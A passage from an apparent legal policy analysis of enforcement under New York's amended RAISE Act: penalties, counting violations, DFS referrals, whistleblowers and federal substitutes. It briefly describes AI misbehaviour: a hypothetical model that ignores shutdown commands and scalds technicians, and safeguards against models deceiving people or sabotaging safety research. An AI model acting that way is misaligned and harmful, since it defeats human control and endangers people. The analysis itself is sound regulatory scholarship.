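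The case for DFS is stronger under the current law, which mostly requires the office to collect and read documents. If New York later wanted the office to decide whether models were safe enough to release, it would need many more technical staff, and the advantages of a financial regulator would matter less. Most of the office's current weaknesses come from the Act itself, so any other agency would have had them too. A proposed second version of the law would address some of them. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the proposal would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

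## The Attorney General's power to sue and the lower penalties

The $1,000 a day that the DFS office can charge applies only to registration problems. A penalty for hiding an incident or breaking a safety promise requires a lawsuit. Under section 1427 of S8828, in the text published by the New York State Senate, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
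- makes a false or misleading statement that section 1421 prohibits;
- fails to report an incident as section 1422 requires;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

California's law has the same four grounds in almost the same words, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* shows. A New York judge could use a California ruling on any of them as a guide but would not have to follow it.

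Section 1427 sets no penalty for breaching some of the Act's duties. A company violates the Act if it skips its yearly framework review or destroys the full version of a redacted document after two years instead of five, but it faces a penalty under section 1427 only if it also promised that step in its framework.

### What the Attorney General would have to prove

In any of these cases, the Attorney General would have to show that the company is a large frontier developer and that the Act covers the model. A company that has registered by filing a disclosure statement has in effect conceded the first point. She may still have to show that the model in dispute took more than 10^26 operations to train, because the company's filing doesn't concede that any particular model is covered.

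The Attorney General does not have to show that the company meant to break the law or that the violation itself hurt anyone. Section 1427 preserves a developer's right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for harm from an incident, but that argument would rarely defeat the Attorney General's claim. If a hacker used a company's model to attack a hospital and injured patients, the company could still owe a penalty for not reporting a critical safety incident, even if the injuries were entirely the hacker's fault. The argument could reduce the penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

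#### Missing or non-compliant documents

A missing transparency report is the simplest case to prove. The Attorney General would show that the company released a new frontier model and published no report. It is harder to prove that a published document does not comply. A framework that omits the security of model weights plainly fails, but experts for both sides would argue over whether a framework that gives each of the ten required topics a single paragraph is detailed enough.

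The company could defend itself by showing that the missing information was in its system card or that it had made a permitted redaction. For an internal-use summary, it could answer that it had made no assessment to summarize, or that the DFS office had agreed to a later date.

A disclosure statement is probably also a document that a company must "transmit". If so, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million from a company that fails to register, in addition to the office's daily penalty.

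#### False or misleading statements

Here the Attorney General must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement and that the error was material, meaning important enough to matter to the people relying on the statement. A false claim that a model never gives bad medical advice would probably not count, because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk or the framework.

The Act does not specify who must prove the defense that a statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A court would probably put the burden on the company, because the provision is worded as an exemption and the company has the evidence of what it knew. Many of these cases would depend on the company's internal test results.

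#### Unreported incidents

To win a case over an unreported incident, the Attorney General must prove that the event met the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, that the 72-hour reporting period had started, and that the company did not report the incident within that period. Most of the evidence would be the company's internal emails, security alerts and activity logs.

The text provides one specific defense, that the company had declared its intent to use a federal reporting system designated by the DFS office and had met that system's requirements. Companies will probably argue more often that the event didn't qualify as a reportable incident.

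#### Breaches of the company's own framework

The Attorney General would compare what the company did with the framework that applied at the time. The company's best defense may be that it had already changed the framework. The advocacy group ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company can discard a commitment under the California law simply by publishing an updated policy. New York's text has the same weakness, because a company must publish a justification for a change, but the justification does not have to be good.

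A company can also dispute what its framework means. In an early example from February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high". The group said that this rating triggered special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

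OpenAI denied any violation, saying a model needed those safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report it had published with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

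A New York court hearing such a case would have to interpret the disputed sentence and then decide how independently the model could work. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that independence and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Act doesn't give courts a rule for interpreting an unclear framework. If judges always accepted the company's interpretation, companies would benefit from writing vague frameworks.

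New York's requirement of detail partly addresses the problem of vague frameworks. If a framework is so unclear that nobody can tell when a safeguard applies, it may not describe "in detail" how the company handles the risk. The Attorney General could then argue that the company either violated its framework or published one that doesn't comply with the law.

### The maximum penalties

The amendments cut both of the June 2025 bill's maximum penalties by 90%. California's lawmakers had made a similar cut before passing SB 53, reducing its maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly committee's analysis. The table shows the most a company could owe for a first violation and four later ones. The percentages are for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, roughly the smallest subject to these penalties under the amended Act.

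| | June 2025 bill | Amended Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each later violation | $30 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| One first and four later violations | $130 million | $13 million | $5 million |
| Total as a share of $500 million | 26% | 2.6% | 1% |

New York's current maximum penalty for the same company is 0.2% of annual revenue for a first violation and 0.6% for each later one. A court would probably order much less for a minor lapse, since the amount depends on severity.

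The $130 million figure assumes that the June 2025 bill allowed a separate $30 million for each later violation. The bill's phrase was "any subsequent violation". In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, written shortly before the bill passed, Frazier (2025) read the $30 million as a single limit for all later violations combined, for a total of $40 million. S8828 removes this doubt by using "per subsequent violation".

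A $10 million penalty could have seriously threatened a laboratory that spent heavily on computing but sold very little. The new revenue test already exempts such laboratories from these penalties, so the need to protect them doesn't explain why companies with billions of dollars in revenue also needed a 90% reduction.

### How many violations

The Act does not specify how to count violations, and the count could matter more than the caps. A company that publishes its framework 100 days late would face a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first offense if the whole delay is a single violation, but $298 million if each day is a separate violation.

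A court would probably count a document that is 100 days late as one violation. Section 1428 imposes a daily penalty on companies that fail to register, so the drafters knew how to write one and did not include it in section 1427. A different California AI law, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, expressly makes each day a separate violation. Without similar words in section 1427, the Attorney General would have a hard time seeking a separate penalty for each day a document is late.

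Separate acts are easier to count as separate violations. If an executive made the same false claim about a model's safety in ten interviews, the company arguably made ten prohibited statements, with a maximum penalty of $28 million. A single release can also violate the Act in several ways. Suppose a company promises outside testing in its framework, skips it, and then writes in its transparency report that the testing took place. It has broken its framework and made a false statement about its compliance. The report may also be non-compliant, because it misstates the outside evaluators' role. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $7 million, although the company could argue that the false statement and the defective report are a single violation.

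It is also unclear when a violation counts as "subsequent". The ordinary meaning is a violation that happened after another one. A company might argue that the higher cap applies only after a court has found an earlier violation, because only then has the company been warned. On that reading, five violations in a company's first lawsuit would cost it at most $5 million, the same as in California. The ordinary meaning fits the text better, because section 1427 does not mention an earlier judgment.

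### Whether the penalties deter

Frazier doubted that even the original penalties would work. He argued that a laboratory will probably treat violations as "a cost of doing business" if a $10 million fine is a small fraction of its revenue. The maximum for a first violation is now $1 million. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes the same criticism of SB 53, calling its $1 million cap potentially "trivial" beside the revenues and market values of the companies it covers.

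A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The $13 million maximum for five violations would be less than 0.07% of its revenue for the year.

The main reply is that a lawsuit hurts a company beyond the fine. It takes up executives' and engineers' time, and the company may have to hand over internal documents it would rather keep private. Customers may leave and investors may ask questions. A company that keeps breaking the law also faces the higher cap for each repeat violation, and its record could persuade lawmakers to pass a stricter law.

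According to the Stanford essay, this reply rests on the theory that once information is public, markets and reputation will discipline companies without much action by the state. The essay considers this inadequate for a technology that could cause a catastrophe, and notes that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 crash. The OpenAI dispute gives some support to both sides. A small watchdog group got national coverage for an alleged violation without a lawsuit, and OpenAI had to explain its decision in public, but the company defended the release.

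Publicity also works only if people learn of the problem. Anyone can see that a framework is missing from a company's website, but an unreported incident may stay secret. Even reported incidents are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public might not learn of an incident, reported or not, unless the Attorney General sued.

The penalties' deterrent effect will depend mostly on what compliance costs, and it will be weakest where a company has the most to gain from cutting corners on safety. Publishing a transparency report is cheap, so a possible $1 million fine and some bad press are probably enough to make a company do it. But delaying a major model by two months to finish the safety tests promised in a framework could cost a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the fine gives it almost no additional reason to wait.

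Higher caps might, however, lead companies to promise less in their frameworks. LawAI, a legal research group that defended an earlier version of the bill, considered it a strength that the penalties were unlikely to ruin the companies they covered. But those penalties were far higher than the current ones, and a cap can be much higher than $1 million without ruining a company with $20 billion in revenue.

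### Court orders and private lawsuits

The June 2025 bill also let the Attorney General ask for "injunctive or declaratory relief", according to the New York State Senate's text, meaning a court order to stop a violation or a formal declaration that a company's conduct was unlawful. Section 1427 mentions only penalties. If a company repeatedly released models without the tests it had promised, the Attorney General could use that section to seek money for each breach, but not an order to stop.

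The Attorney General may be able to get such an order under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which lets her ask a court to stop a business from continuing "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts", as quoted by Leagle. Several RAISE Act violations by one company might qualify. Section 1424 expressly leaves remedies under existing law in place, which gives her the better argument if a company objects that the Legislature deliberately removed court orders from the Act. The New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025) shows that she can also seek court orders and repayment to victims, and issue subpoenas before suing, under the state's general law against deceptive, unfair and abusive business practices.

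Only the Attorney General can sue under the RAISE Act. Section 1427 bars private lawsuits, as the June 2025 bill did. A person injured in an AI disaster could still sue for negligence or under another existing law, but could not collect anything for the company's failure to publish a framework or report an incident.

LawAI defended the ban on private suits as a protection against vexatious litigation. The Stanford essay objects that a similar arrangement in California makes enforcement depend on one office with hundreds of other priorities. That concern applies equally to New York, where nobody else could seek these penalties if the Attorney General decided not to sue.

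### The ASSET Unit and evidence from insiders

James is addressing the problem of competing priorities with the new ASSET Unit. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel for the Attorney General's Economic Justice Division, will lead it, and EconoTimes reported that hiring was under way. The unit will be part of that division and work closely with the office's Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

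Besides leading enforcement of the RAISE Act, the unit will develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office, StateScoop reported. The other laws it can use include a requirement that advertisers disclose AI-generated performers, a ban on distributing harmful intimate images, and restrictions on chatbot features for children that start in June 2027. These laws could easily take up most of its time, because the public will regularly complain about scams and harmful chatbots, while violations of the RAISE Act may be rare and hard to detect.

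Frazier warned in 2025 that attorneys general are usually short of staff and expertise, and that an overstretched office might pursue the smallest laboratories because they have weaker legal teams. The amended Act mostly removes that risk by limiting these penalties to large developers. But this limit also means that nearly every case will be against a company that can afford excellent lawyers and knows far more about its models than the state does. The unit will need people who can interpret a model's test results as well as lawyers who can read a framework.

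The Attorney General's office will also need evidence. ARI predicted that enforcement of California's SB 53 would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state Attorney General's own suspicions, and might reach only fairly egregious cases. New York has an additional source, because the DFS office can forward companies' confidential reports, but a company's own reports are unlikely to reveal an incident it decided to hide.

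Employees can fill some of this gap. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) reported on 17 September 2026 that the state was "now actively soliciting" complaints from workers at AI companies. James's office directed them to its secure whistleblower portal, where they can report unsafe or illegal practices confidentially and anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The alert did not name a particular company or investigation.

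Anonymity matters more in New York than in California because the RAISE Act does not itself protect employees from retaliation. But anonymous complaints are harder to use, since investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions and an unsigned message is weak evidence in court. They are mainly useful for showing investigators where to look. An engineer who knows that a promised safety test never took place could name the model, the date and the team responsible, and the Attorney General could then seek records to prove it.

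## How enforcement is divided between the office and the Attorney General

The Attorney General can sue a large developer over most breaches of the Act, but the confidential reports that would reveal many of those breaches go to the DFS office. The table shows how the Act divides the work, based on the text of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The Attorney General has to ask a court for any penalty that the table assigns to her.

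| Duty | Who receives the information | Who can make rules | Who can penalize a large developer | Who can penalize a smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | The public, on the company's website | DFS office | Attorney General | Duty does not apply |
| Transparency report | The public, on the company's website | DFS office | Attorney General | Nobody under the Act |
| Critical safety incident report | DFS office | DFS office | Attorney General | Nobody under the Act |
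| 24-hour warning of danger to life | Police or another appropriate authority | DFS office | Attorney General | Nobody under the Act |
| Internal-use summary | DFS office | DFS office | Attorney General | Duty does not apply |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | No set recipient | DFS office | Attorney General | Nobody under the Act |
| Disclosure statement | DFS office | DFS office | DFS office, and probably the Attorney General | Duty does not apply |
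| Fee assessment | DFS, which collects the money | DFS office | DFS office | Duty does not apply |

The DFS office can make rules about every duty in the table, but it can impose penalties only for the last two. *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), published by *Finger Lakes* the week of the signing, said the office would "monitor compliance". For most duties it can do little more than that, though if it notices a breach, it can press the company to fix it or tell the Attorney General.

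### What reaches the Attorney General

The June 2025 bill, as the New York State Senate published it, required large developers to send incident disclosures and redacted safety protocols directly to the Attorney General. The amendments sent incident reports to the DFS office instead, but MultiState notes that they kept the Attorney General as the enforcer.

Under section 1422(5) of the amended Act, the office "may transmit" incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, and it "shall consider" sending them to the Attorney General "as appropriate". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's power to share incident reports as an authorization. The duty to consider adds little to that power. The office has no deadline for deciding and does not have to give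 reasons or tell the Attorney General that a report exists. An official who reads a report, briefly considers a referral and decides against it has complied. A court might order the office to consider a referral if it never did, but New York courts do not normally tell an agency how to use its discretion.

The office faces few obstacles if it wants to share reports with the Attorney General. Reports stay exempt from the Freedom of Information Law after a referral. The office may weigh the risks to trade secrets or security before it sends anything, but it doesn't have to, so it could send the Attorney General every incident report on the day it arrives.

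Without a referral, the Attorney General can still read the published frameworks and transparency reports, receive tips through her whistleblower portal, and use her subpoena powers under other laws if she has grounds to investigate. New York's data breach law also requires companies to notify her office when a breach exposes residents' private information, so she would probably hear from the company if a model stole customer records.

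Problems that stay inside a company are harder for the Attorney General to discover. If an internal-use summary revealed that a company had been skipping tests it promised in its framework, only the company and the DFS office would know. The office's yearly report would not help her much, because it must anonymize incidents and she is not on its list of recipients.

Section 1427 does not require a referral before the Attorney General can sue, but without one she may not learn of a violation, or may learn of it too late. New York generally allows three years to sue for a penalty created by statute, so a report from 2027 that stayed in DFS files until 2031 would probably be useless to her.

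Selective referral could also hide repeated violations from the Attorney General. If a company reported five incidents a few days late and the office judged each delay too minor to refer, she would not know about the five delays. She would need that history to seek the higher penalty for repeat violations, or to argue under the Executive Law that the company was repeatedly breaking the law.

### Two penalties for a bad disclosure statement

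If a large developer names the wrong owners in its disclosure statement, the DFS office can charge it $1,000 for each day it fails to correct the error. The Attorney General can probably sue as well, because section 1427 covers a company that fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document" required under the Act.

The company's best defense is that section 1427 does not mention filing. The Act requires companies to *publish* frameworks, *transmit* internal-use summaries and *file* disclosure statements. The drafters took section 1427's wording from SB 53, which has no disclosure statement, so they may never have considered whether the section covered one. The company could also argue that the Legislature chose $1,000 a day as the penalty for exactly this breach.

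The Attorney General has the better argument. Filing a document with an agency means sending it there, which is the ordinary meaning of "transmit". Under section 1428(5), the office's penalties are also "in addition to any other penalty or liability" under the Act. Only section 1427 sets other penalties, so those words would have almost no effect if she could never sue over registration.

A company that registers late could therefore owe the office's daily penalty and up to $1 million more in court. The Act does not specify which agency acts first, or whether the second penalty should take account of the first. A judge could still consider an earlier penalty, since the court penalty depends on severity.

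The office's hearing could matter more than the sum at stake there suggests. New York courts generally do not let a party reargue an issue it lost in a trial-like agency hearing if it had a fair chance to contest the issue there. If the office found after such a hearing that the company had concealed an owner, the Attorney General could probably rely on that finding in her lawsuit, so a well-advised company would defend itself at the hearing as if it could lose $1 million.

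Late payment of the fee assessment is different. A payment isn't a document, so only the office can act on it.

### Who enforces the office's rules

Suppose the DFS office adopts a rule that requires a written follow-up report 30 days after every critical safety incident, and a large developer ignores it. The office cannot fine the developer, because it can impose penalties only for violations involving registration and fees.

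The Attorney General can probably sue. Section 1427 doesn't mention rules, but it covers documents that companies must transmit "under this article", and a rule made under section 1429 gets its legal force from that article. The same reasoning would apply to a rule requiring companies to send their frameworks to the office. She would have more trouble using the separate ground for unreported incidents, because it refers to what section 1422 itself requires.

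Breaking a rule that required conduct instead of a document would not fall under any of the four grounds for a penalty in section 1427. For example, if the office required companies to answer its questions by telephone within a day, the Attorney General could not seek a penalty from a company that failed to answer, unless the company had promised in its framework to follow the office's rules. The office can avoid this problem by writing each rule as a requirement to send or publish something.

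#### Whose reading a court would follow

The two agencies could also interpret the Act differently. For example, the office could advise companies that a page on each of the ten topics is enough to describe "in detail" how they handle risk, and the Attorney General could then sue a company for providing only that much.

The judge would decide what the Act means, but might give the office's view some weight. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance Co.* (1980), New York's highest court explained that judges should defer to an agency when a question depends on its knowledge of how an industry operates or on its evaluation of facts, but have little reason to defer when the question is purely how to read a statute. A judge might therefore give weight to the office's view on how much detail a useful description of a biological risk test contains. The office's view would count for much less on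 whether a "subsequent" violation requires an earlier court judgment.

A formal rule would carry more weight than informal advice, because the Legislature gave the power to make rules to the office and not to the Attorney General. It would also be awkward for the Attorney General to attack a rule, because her lawyers normally defend state agencies and would usually have to argue that the rule was valid if a developer sued to overturn it. Even informal advice could help a company, which would argue that the state shouldn't punish it for doing what a state regulator had told it was enough.

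The office is new and has few technical specialists, so it has a weaker claim to expertise than the banking and insurance staff elsewhere in DFS. A judge may be less willing to defer to it in its first years.

### Smaller frontier developers

Section 1427 sets no penalty for a smaller frontier developer that breaks the Act, and Davis Polk likewise describes both agencies' enforcement powers as applying to large frontier developers.

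Section 1428(5) lets the office penalize "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure statement. The office can't use this provision against smaller developers, because the Act requires a disclosure statement only from large ones. The Act never defines "large frontier model," and the phrase is probably a drafting slip.

The June 2025 bill had no such gap because all its duties and penalties applied to the same companies. The amendments added a second category, for smaller developers, taken from SB 53 along with a penalty section that does not cover them.

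The Attorney General could also seek a court order under the Executive Law, which defines "repeated" illegal acts to include conduct that affects more than one person, so a single hidden incident that endangered many people might qualify. If a small developer lied to customers about safety, she could use the state's general law against deceptive business practices, which allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. Neither law fits well when a company has only failed to send a form to the DFS office.

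Knowingly filing a false written statement with a public office can also be a crime in New York. A small developer with something to hide therefore has a reason not to report an incident, because it could be prosecuted for a dishonest report but faces no fine under the RAISE Act for failing to report.

The Act doesn't settle whether the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that hid an incident before it became a large frontier developer and still hasn't reported it. Suppose a company's revenue was $400 million in 2026 and $700 million in 2027, so it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028. If it hid an incident in November 2027 and still hasn't reported it, the Attorney General could argue that a large developer is now failing to report. The company would answer that it broke the rule once, in November, when no penalty applied.

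Few companies can afford to train a frontier model on revenue of $500 million or less, so the gap may affect only a handful. But they are likely to be heavily funded laboratories whose models could be as dangerous as anyone's. A $1 million fine could hurt a real start-up, but that is a poor reason to have no fine rather than a lower maximum, particularly when the court already sets the amount according to severity.

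### A late incident report, step by step

A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in annual revenue. On Monday, 1 March 2027, one of its frontier models is running the cooling system of a data center near Buffalo. The model ignores repeated commands to shut off a pump, and hot water scalds two technicians. By 9 a.m. the site's managers know about the injuries and the ignored commands, so the developer's incident report is due at 9 a.m. on Thursday. The company is about to announce a new product and waits for its lawyers to finish an inquiry. On 18 March, two weeks late, it reports a loss of control.

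1. The DFS office must review the report, but it chooses how soon and how closely. A reviewer notices that 17 days passed between the incident and the report.
2. The office chooses whether to ask questions. It writes to the company's first contact to find out when managers learned that the model had ignored commands. The company replies that it reported within 72 hours of determining, on 16 March, that an incident had occurred.
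3. The office must consider sending the report to the Attorney General, but it chooses whether to send it. It could accept a promise of faster reports in the future, and the matter would probably end there unless an employee or a journalist contacted her. Suppose it refers the report in May.
4. The Attorney General chooses whether to investigate. Her ASSET Unit may have scams and chatbot cases that look more urgent.
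5. She chooses what evidence to seek. She subpoenas the managers' messages, and if the company resists, a judge decides whether it must hand them over. One message, sent at 8:40 a.m. on 1 March, describes the pump and the ignored commands.
6. She chooses whether to sue, settle or close the case, and which violations to allege. The late report is one. If the company promised in its framework to meet all legal reporting deadlines, she could allege a breach of the framework too.
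7. A judge must decide whether the company violated the Act, and has discretion over the amount. The maximum is $1 million for one violation, or $4 million for two if the second counts as a subsequent violation.

The third step is the most likely to fail because the Attorney General can't question a decision she doesn't know about. The public couldn't question it either, since incident reports are exempt from disclosure. The second step also affects the seventh, because if the office wrote back to accept 16 March as the starting date, the company would show that letter to the judge.

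If the same company had $200 million in revenue and no affiliates, the case could follow the same path until the sixth step. The Attorney General would then have proof that the report was late but could not seek a penalty under the Act.

### California's division

California also separates reporting from enforcement. Its Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and only its Attorney General can sue. The penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers, so California has the same gap for smaller ones.

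California's emergency services office has a simpler job than New York's DFS office. It reviews what developers submit and writes an annual report, but SB 53 gives it no power to fine anyone. Its only express rulemaking power under SB 53 is to designate federal incident-reporting standards that companies can follow instead of the state's. California therefore doesn't face New York's questions about double penalties for registration and about who enforces the regulator's reporting rules.

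New York's text is slightly better on referrals. SB 53 lets the emergency services office pass incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", but does not specifically require it to consider the Attorney General. SB 53 also requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they share a report. In New York, the DFS office can decide whether to consider those risks.

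California's Attorney General, however, depends less on referrals because SB 53 provides a second source of information. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can go directly to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company may not use a contract to stop them. Every frontier developer, large or small, must tell these employees about their rights. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year, in anonymized form, on these employees' disclosures.

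The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection of its own, so an engineer in New York deciding whether to report a hidden incident has to work out whether general labor law would protect them.

California's two agencies have already had a chance to disagree. In August, an emergency services official testified that OpenAI's Hugging Face hack did not require a report. That was his office's interpretation, and SB 53 does not bind the Attorney General to it.

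### The GEICO and Travelers settlements

DFS and the New York Attorney General have worked together on technology cases before. On 25 November 2024 they announced settlements with two car insurers over stolen data (Insurance Journal, *New York Fines GEICO $9.75M, Travelers $1.5M Over Auto Insurance Cyber Breaches*, 2024). GEICO agreed to pay $9.75 million and Travelers $1.55 million.

Hackers had taken driver's license numbers from the insurers' online quoting tools and used some of them to file fraudulent unemployment claims. The attacks on GEICO began in November 2020 and exposed the data of about 116,000 New Yorkers. At Travelers, hackers used stolen login details to enter a website for insurance agents in April 2021, exposing the data of about 4,000 people. The site required a password but no second check of a user's identity, and the company did not notice the breach for more than seven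 months.

DFS's supervision strengthened the case against GEICO. The department had warned the company that hackers were attacking insurers across the industry. According to the consent order, GEICO still failed to review its systems comprehensively, even after separate incidents of its own. A regulator's warning is good evidence in a later case because the company can't easily claim that the danger surprised it. The AI office could create similar evidence by writing to a developer about a weakness in its framework.

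The agencies also combined their legal powers. Hunton's *NY AG and NYDFS Announce $11.3 Million Data Breach Settlement* reports that the agencies alleged violations of the Executive Law, the General Business Law and DFS's cybersecurity regulation. DataGuidance's *AG and NYDFS secure $11.3M from two insurance companies over data breaches* lists two assurances of discontinuance, which are settlements the Attorney General accepts instead of suing.

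Insurance Journal reports that the Attorney General's investigation found that the insurers broke the DFS regulation. The official statement in MLex's *GEICO, Travelers fined $11.3 million by New York for cybersecurity lapses* (2024) attributes that finding to DFS's investigation. The official statement is the better source, and it suggests a sensible division in which DFS judged compliance with its own rules.

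Both insurers agreed to make improvements as well as pay money. GEICO agreed to a full cybersecurity risk assessment and penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. A RAISE Act settlement could include similar commitments, such as outside testing before the next release, even though section 1427 provides only for penalties. For a large developer, such a commitment could matter more than a $1 million fine.

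The precedent has limits because DFS could punish insurers without the Attorney General's help. Insurance Journal counted consent orders with 12 entities under the cybersecurity regulation since 2017, totaling more than $100 million. Insurers need a DFS license to do business, so they have strong reasons to cooperate. The AI office has no license to withdraw and cannot itself fine a developer for hiding an incident.

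GEICO's penalty was also almost ten times the RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation. It came four years after the attacks began, and a frontier model may be obsolete well before a case of that length ends.

### Whether the split makes sense

Companies may speak more openly to a supervisor than to a prosecutor. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, instead of to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can. An engineer at an AI company might similarly be more willing to discuss a doubtful incident with a DFS specialist who does not also prepare lawsuits. The comparison is imperfect because the RAISE Act makes reporting compulsory and lets the office pass a report to the Attorney General.

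A specialist supervisor can also learn from matters that never become lawsuits. Faridi (2026), in *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks*, reports that on 3 December DFS began asking banks, financial technology firms and AI developers how they use and supervise AI systems that carry out tasks for customers. The inquiry concerns consumer finance, not catastrophic risk, but it should teach the department more about how companies control AI agents. It could also take up time that the same experts need for the RAISE Act.

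The Attorney General's independence also makes it harder for a governor to block enforcement, because no governor can order the Attorney General to drop a case. AI companies and their investors lobbied Hochul heavily over this law, and a future governor might be closer to them than she is. If DFS both received the reports and brought all the lawsuits, a governor who wanted to protect the industry would need to influence only one appointee.

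The Attorney General can litigate independently but needs evidence, and the superintendent of Financial Services, whom the governor appoints, controls much of it. The superintendent's position can also be insecure. Hochul appointed Adrienne Harris in 2021, but the State Senate did not confirm her until January 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *NYDFS Fines Three Dozen Auto Insurers $20M for Slow Reporting on Policies* (2025). Faridi calls the current head, Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent, so the office will probably begin enforcing the Act under someone the Senate has not confirmed.

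Dividing enforcement between two political leaders can also blur responsibility. If a serious incident went unpunished, the Attorney General could blame DFS for not referring it, and DFS could reply that she was free to investigate it herself. Because the reports are confidential, voters would find it hard to tell who was right. Conversely, an Attorney General who wanted publicity could sue over a minor lapse that the office had sensibly handled with a phone call.

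The division of roles is defensible, and most of the harm comes from the office's weak duty to refer matters to the Attorney General. New York could keep a specialist supervisor and an independent litigator while requiring the office to copy the Attorney General on every incident report. More people would hold sensitive information, and some companies might write more guarded reports. These drawbacks seem small, because there will be few reports and each would have gone to two agencies anyway under the June 2025 bill. Internal-use summaries are a harder case because they may contain details of unreleased models. The office could reasonably send only those that suggest a violation.

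The agencies can do most of this without a new law. A photograph in StateScoop shows James beside Hochul at the September announcement about the Act, which suggests that relations are good for now. However, WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) names DFS, the state's technology office and its homeland security division as part of the governor's implementation effort, but not the Attorney General. Neither article mentions a formal agreement between her office and DFS.

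A written agreement between the agencies could set a deadline for referrals and name the staff in the ASSET Unit who may read internal-use summaries. It could also require each agency to consult the other before publishing an interpretation of the Act, and specify which agency acts first when a disclosure statement is false. The agencies could publish nearly all of the agreement without revealing confidential information, and companies would then know who would read their incident reports before they had a first incident to report.

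## Federal substitutes for state reports and federal challenges to state AI laws

The amended Act lets the DFS office accept federal incident reports in place of New York's if the federal standard is at least as demanding. President Trump instead wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state laws. Congress had enacted neither standard by early December 2026.

### Replacing a New York report with a federal one

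Section 1422(8) to (10) of S8828, as the New York State Senate publishes it, works as follows:

1. The DFS office may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal reporting standard must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any report to New York.
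2. A frontier developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to the office.
3. The developer then satisfies New York's incident-reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard. It must send the office a copy of each federal incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the New York Act.
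5. If the standard stops meeting the conditions in the first step, the office must revoke the designation. The developer can also withdraw its declaration.

The substitution covers only incident reports, including the 24-hour warning of danger to life. The developer must still meet all the Act's other requirements.

The Act doesn't define "substantially equivalent". A federal rule that gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, would probably not qualify, because New York allows only 72 hours. A rule that didn't require developers to report a model deceiving them would probably not qualify either.

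Developers may find that the option isn't worth much, because it only saves them from writing a second report. Suppose Congress requires incident reports within 48 hours, the office designates that rule, and a large developer declares that it will follow it. The developer then reports an injury after 60 hours, with a copy to DFS. The report would have been on time under New York's ordinary rule, but the developer missed the federal deadline it had chosen. It has therefore violated the Act, and the Attorney General could probably seek up to $1 million.

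A designated standard could also become weaker. If Congress later extended the 48 hours to 30 days, the office would have to revoke the designation, but developers could rely on the weaker rule until it did. Repealing a regulation in New York normally takes months, although agencies can act faster in an emergency.

No designation can be in effect yet, because section 1422 starts on 1 January 2027. Existing federal rules also look like poor candidates. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but this rule is meant to inform investors. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure calls for reports of serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, which matches New York's deadline, but it concerns attacks on computer systems, not models that injure people or deceive their developers.

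A federal agency could create a better candidate for a federal substitute without waiting for Congress, since New York accepts guidance documents as well as laws. Guidance is normally voluntary, but New York law would require developers to follow it once they had declared that they would.

### What an executive order can do to a state law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies. It cannot repeal, suspend or amend a state law, so a company that ignored the RAISE Act could not use the order as a defense.

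Federal law does override conflicting state law, but it has to come from Congress or from an agency using power that Congress gave it. A court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. A president can push toward either result by having government lawyers sue, asking agencies to write rules, and withholding some federal money. Trump's order uses all of these methods:

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Progress |
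|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Done on 9 January |
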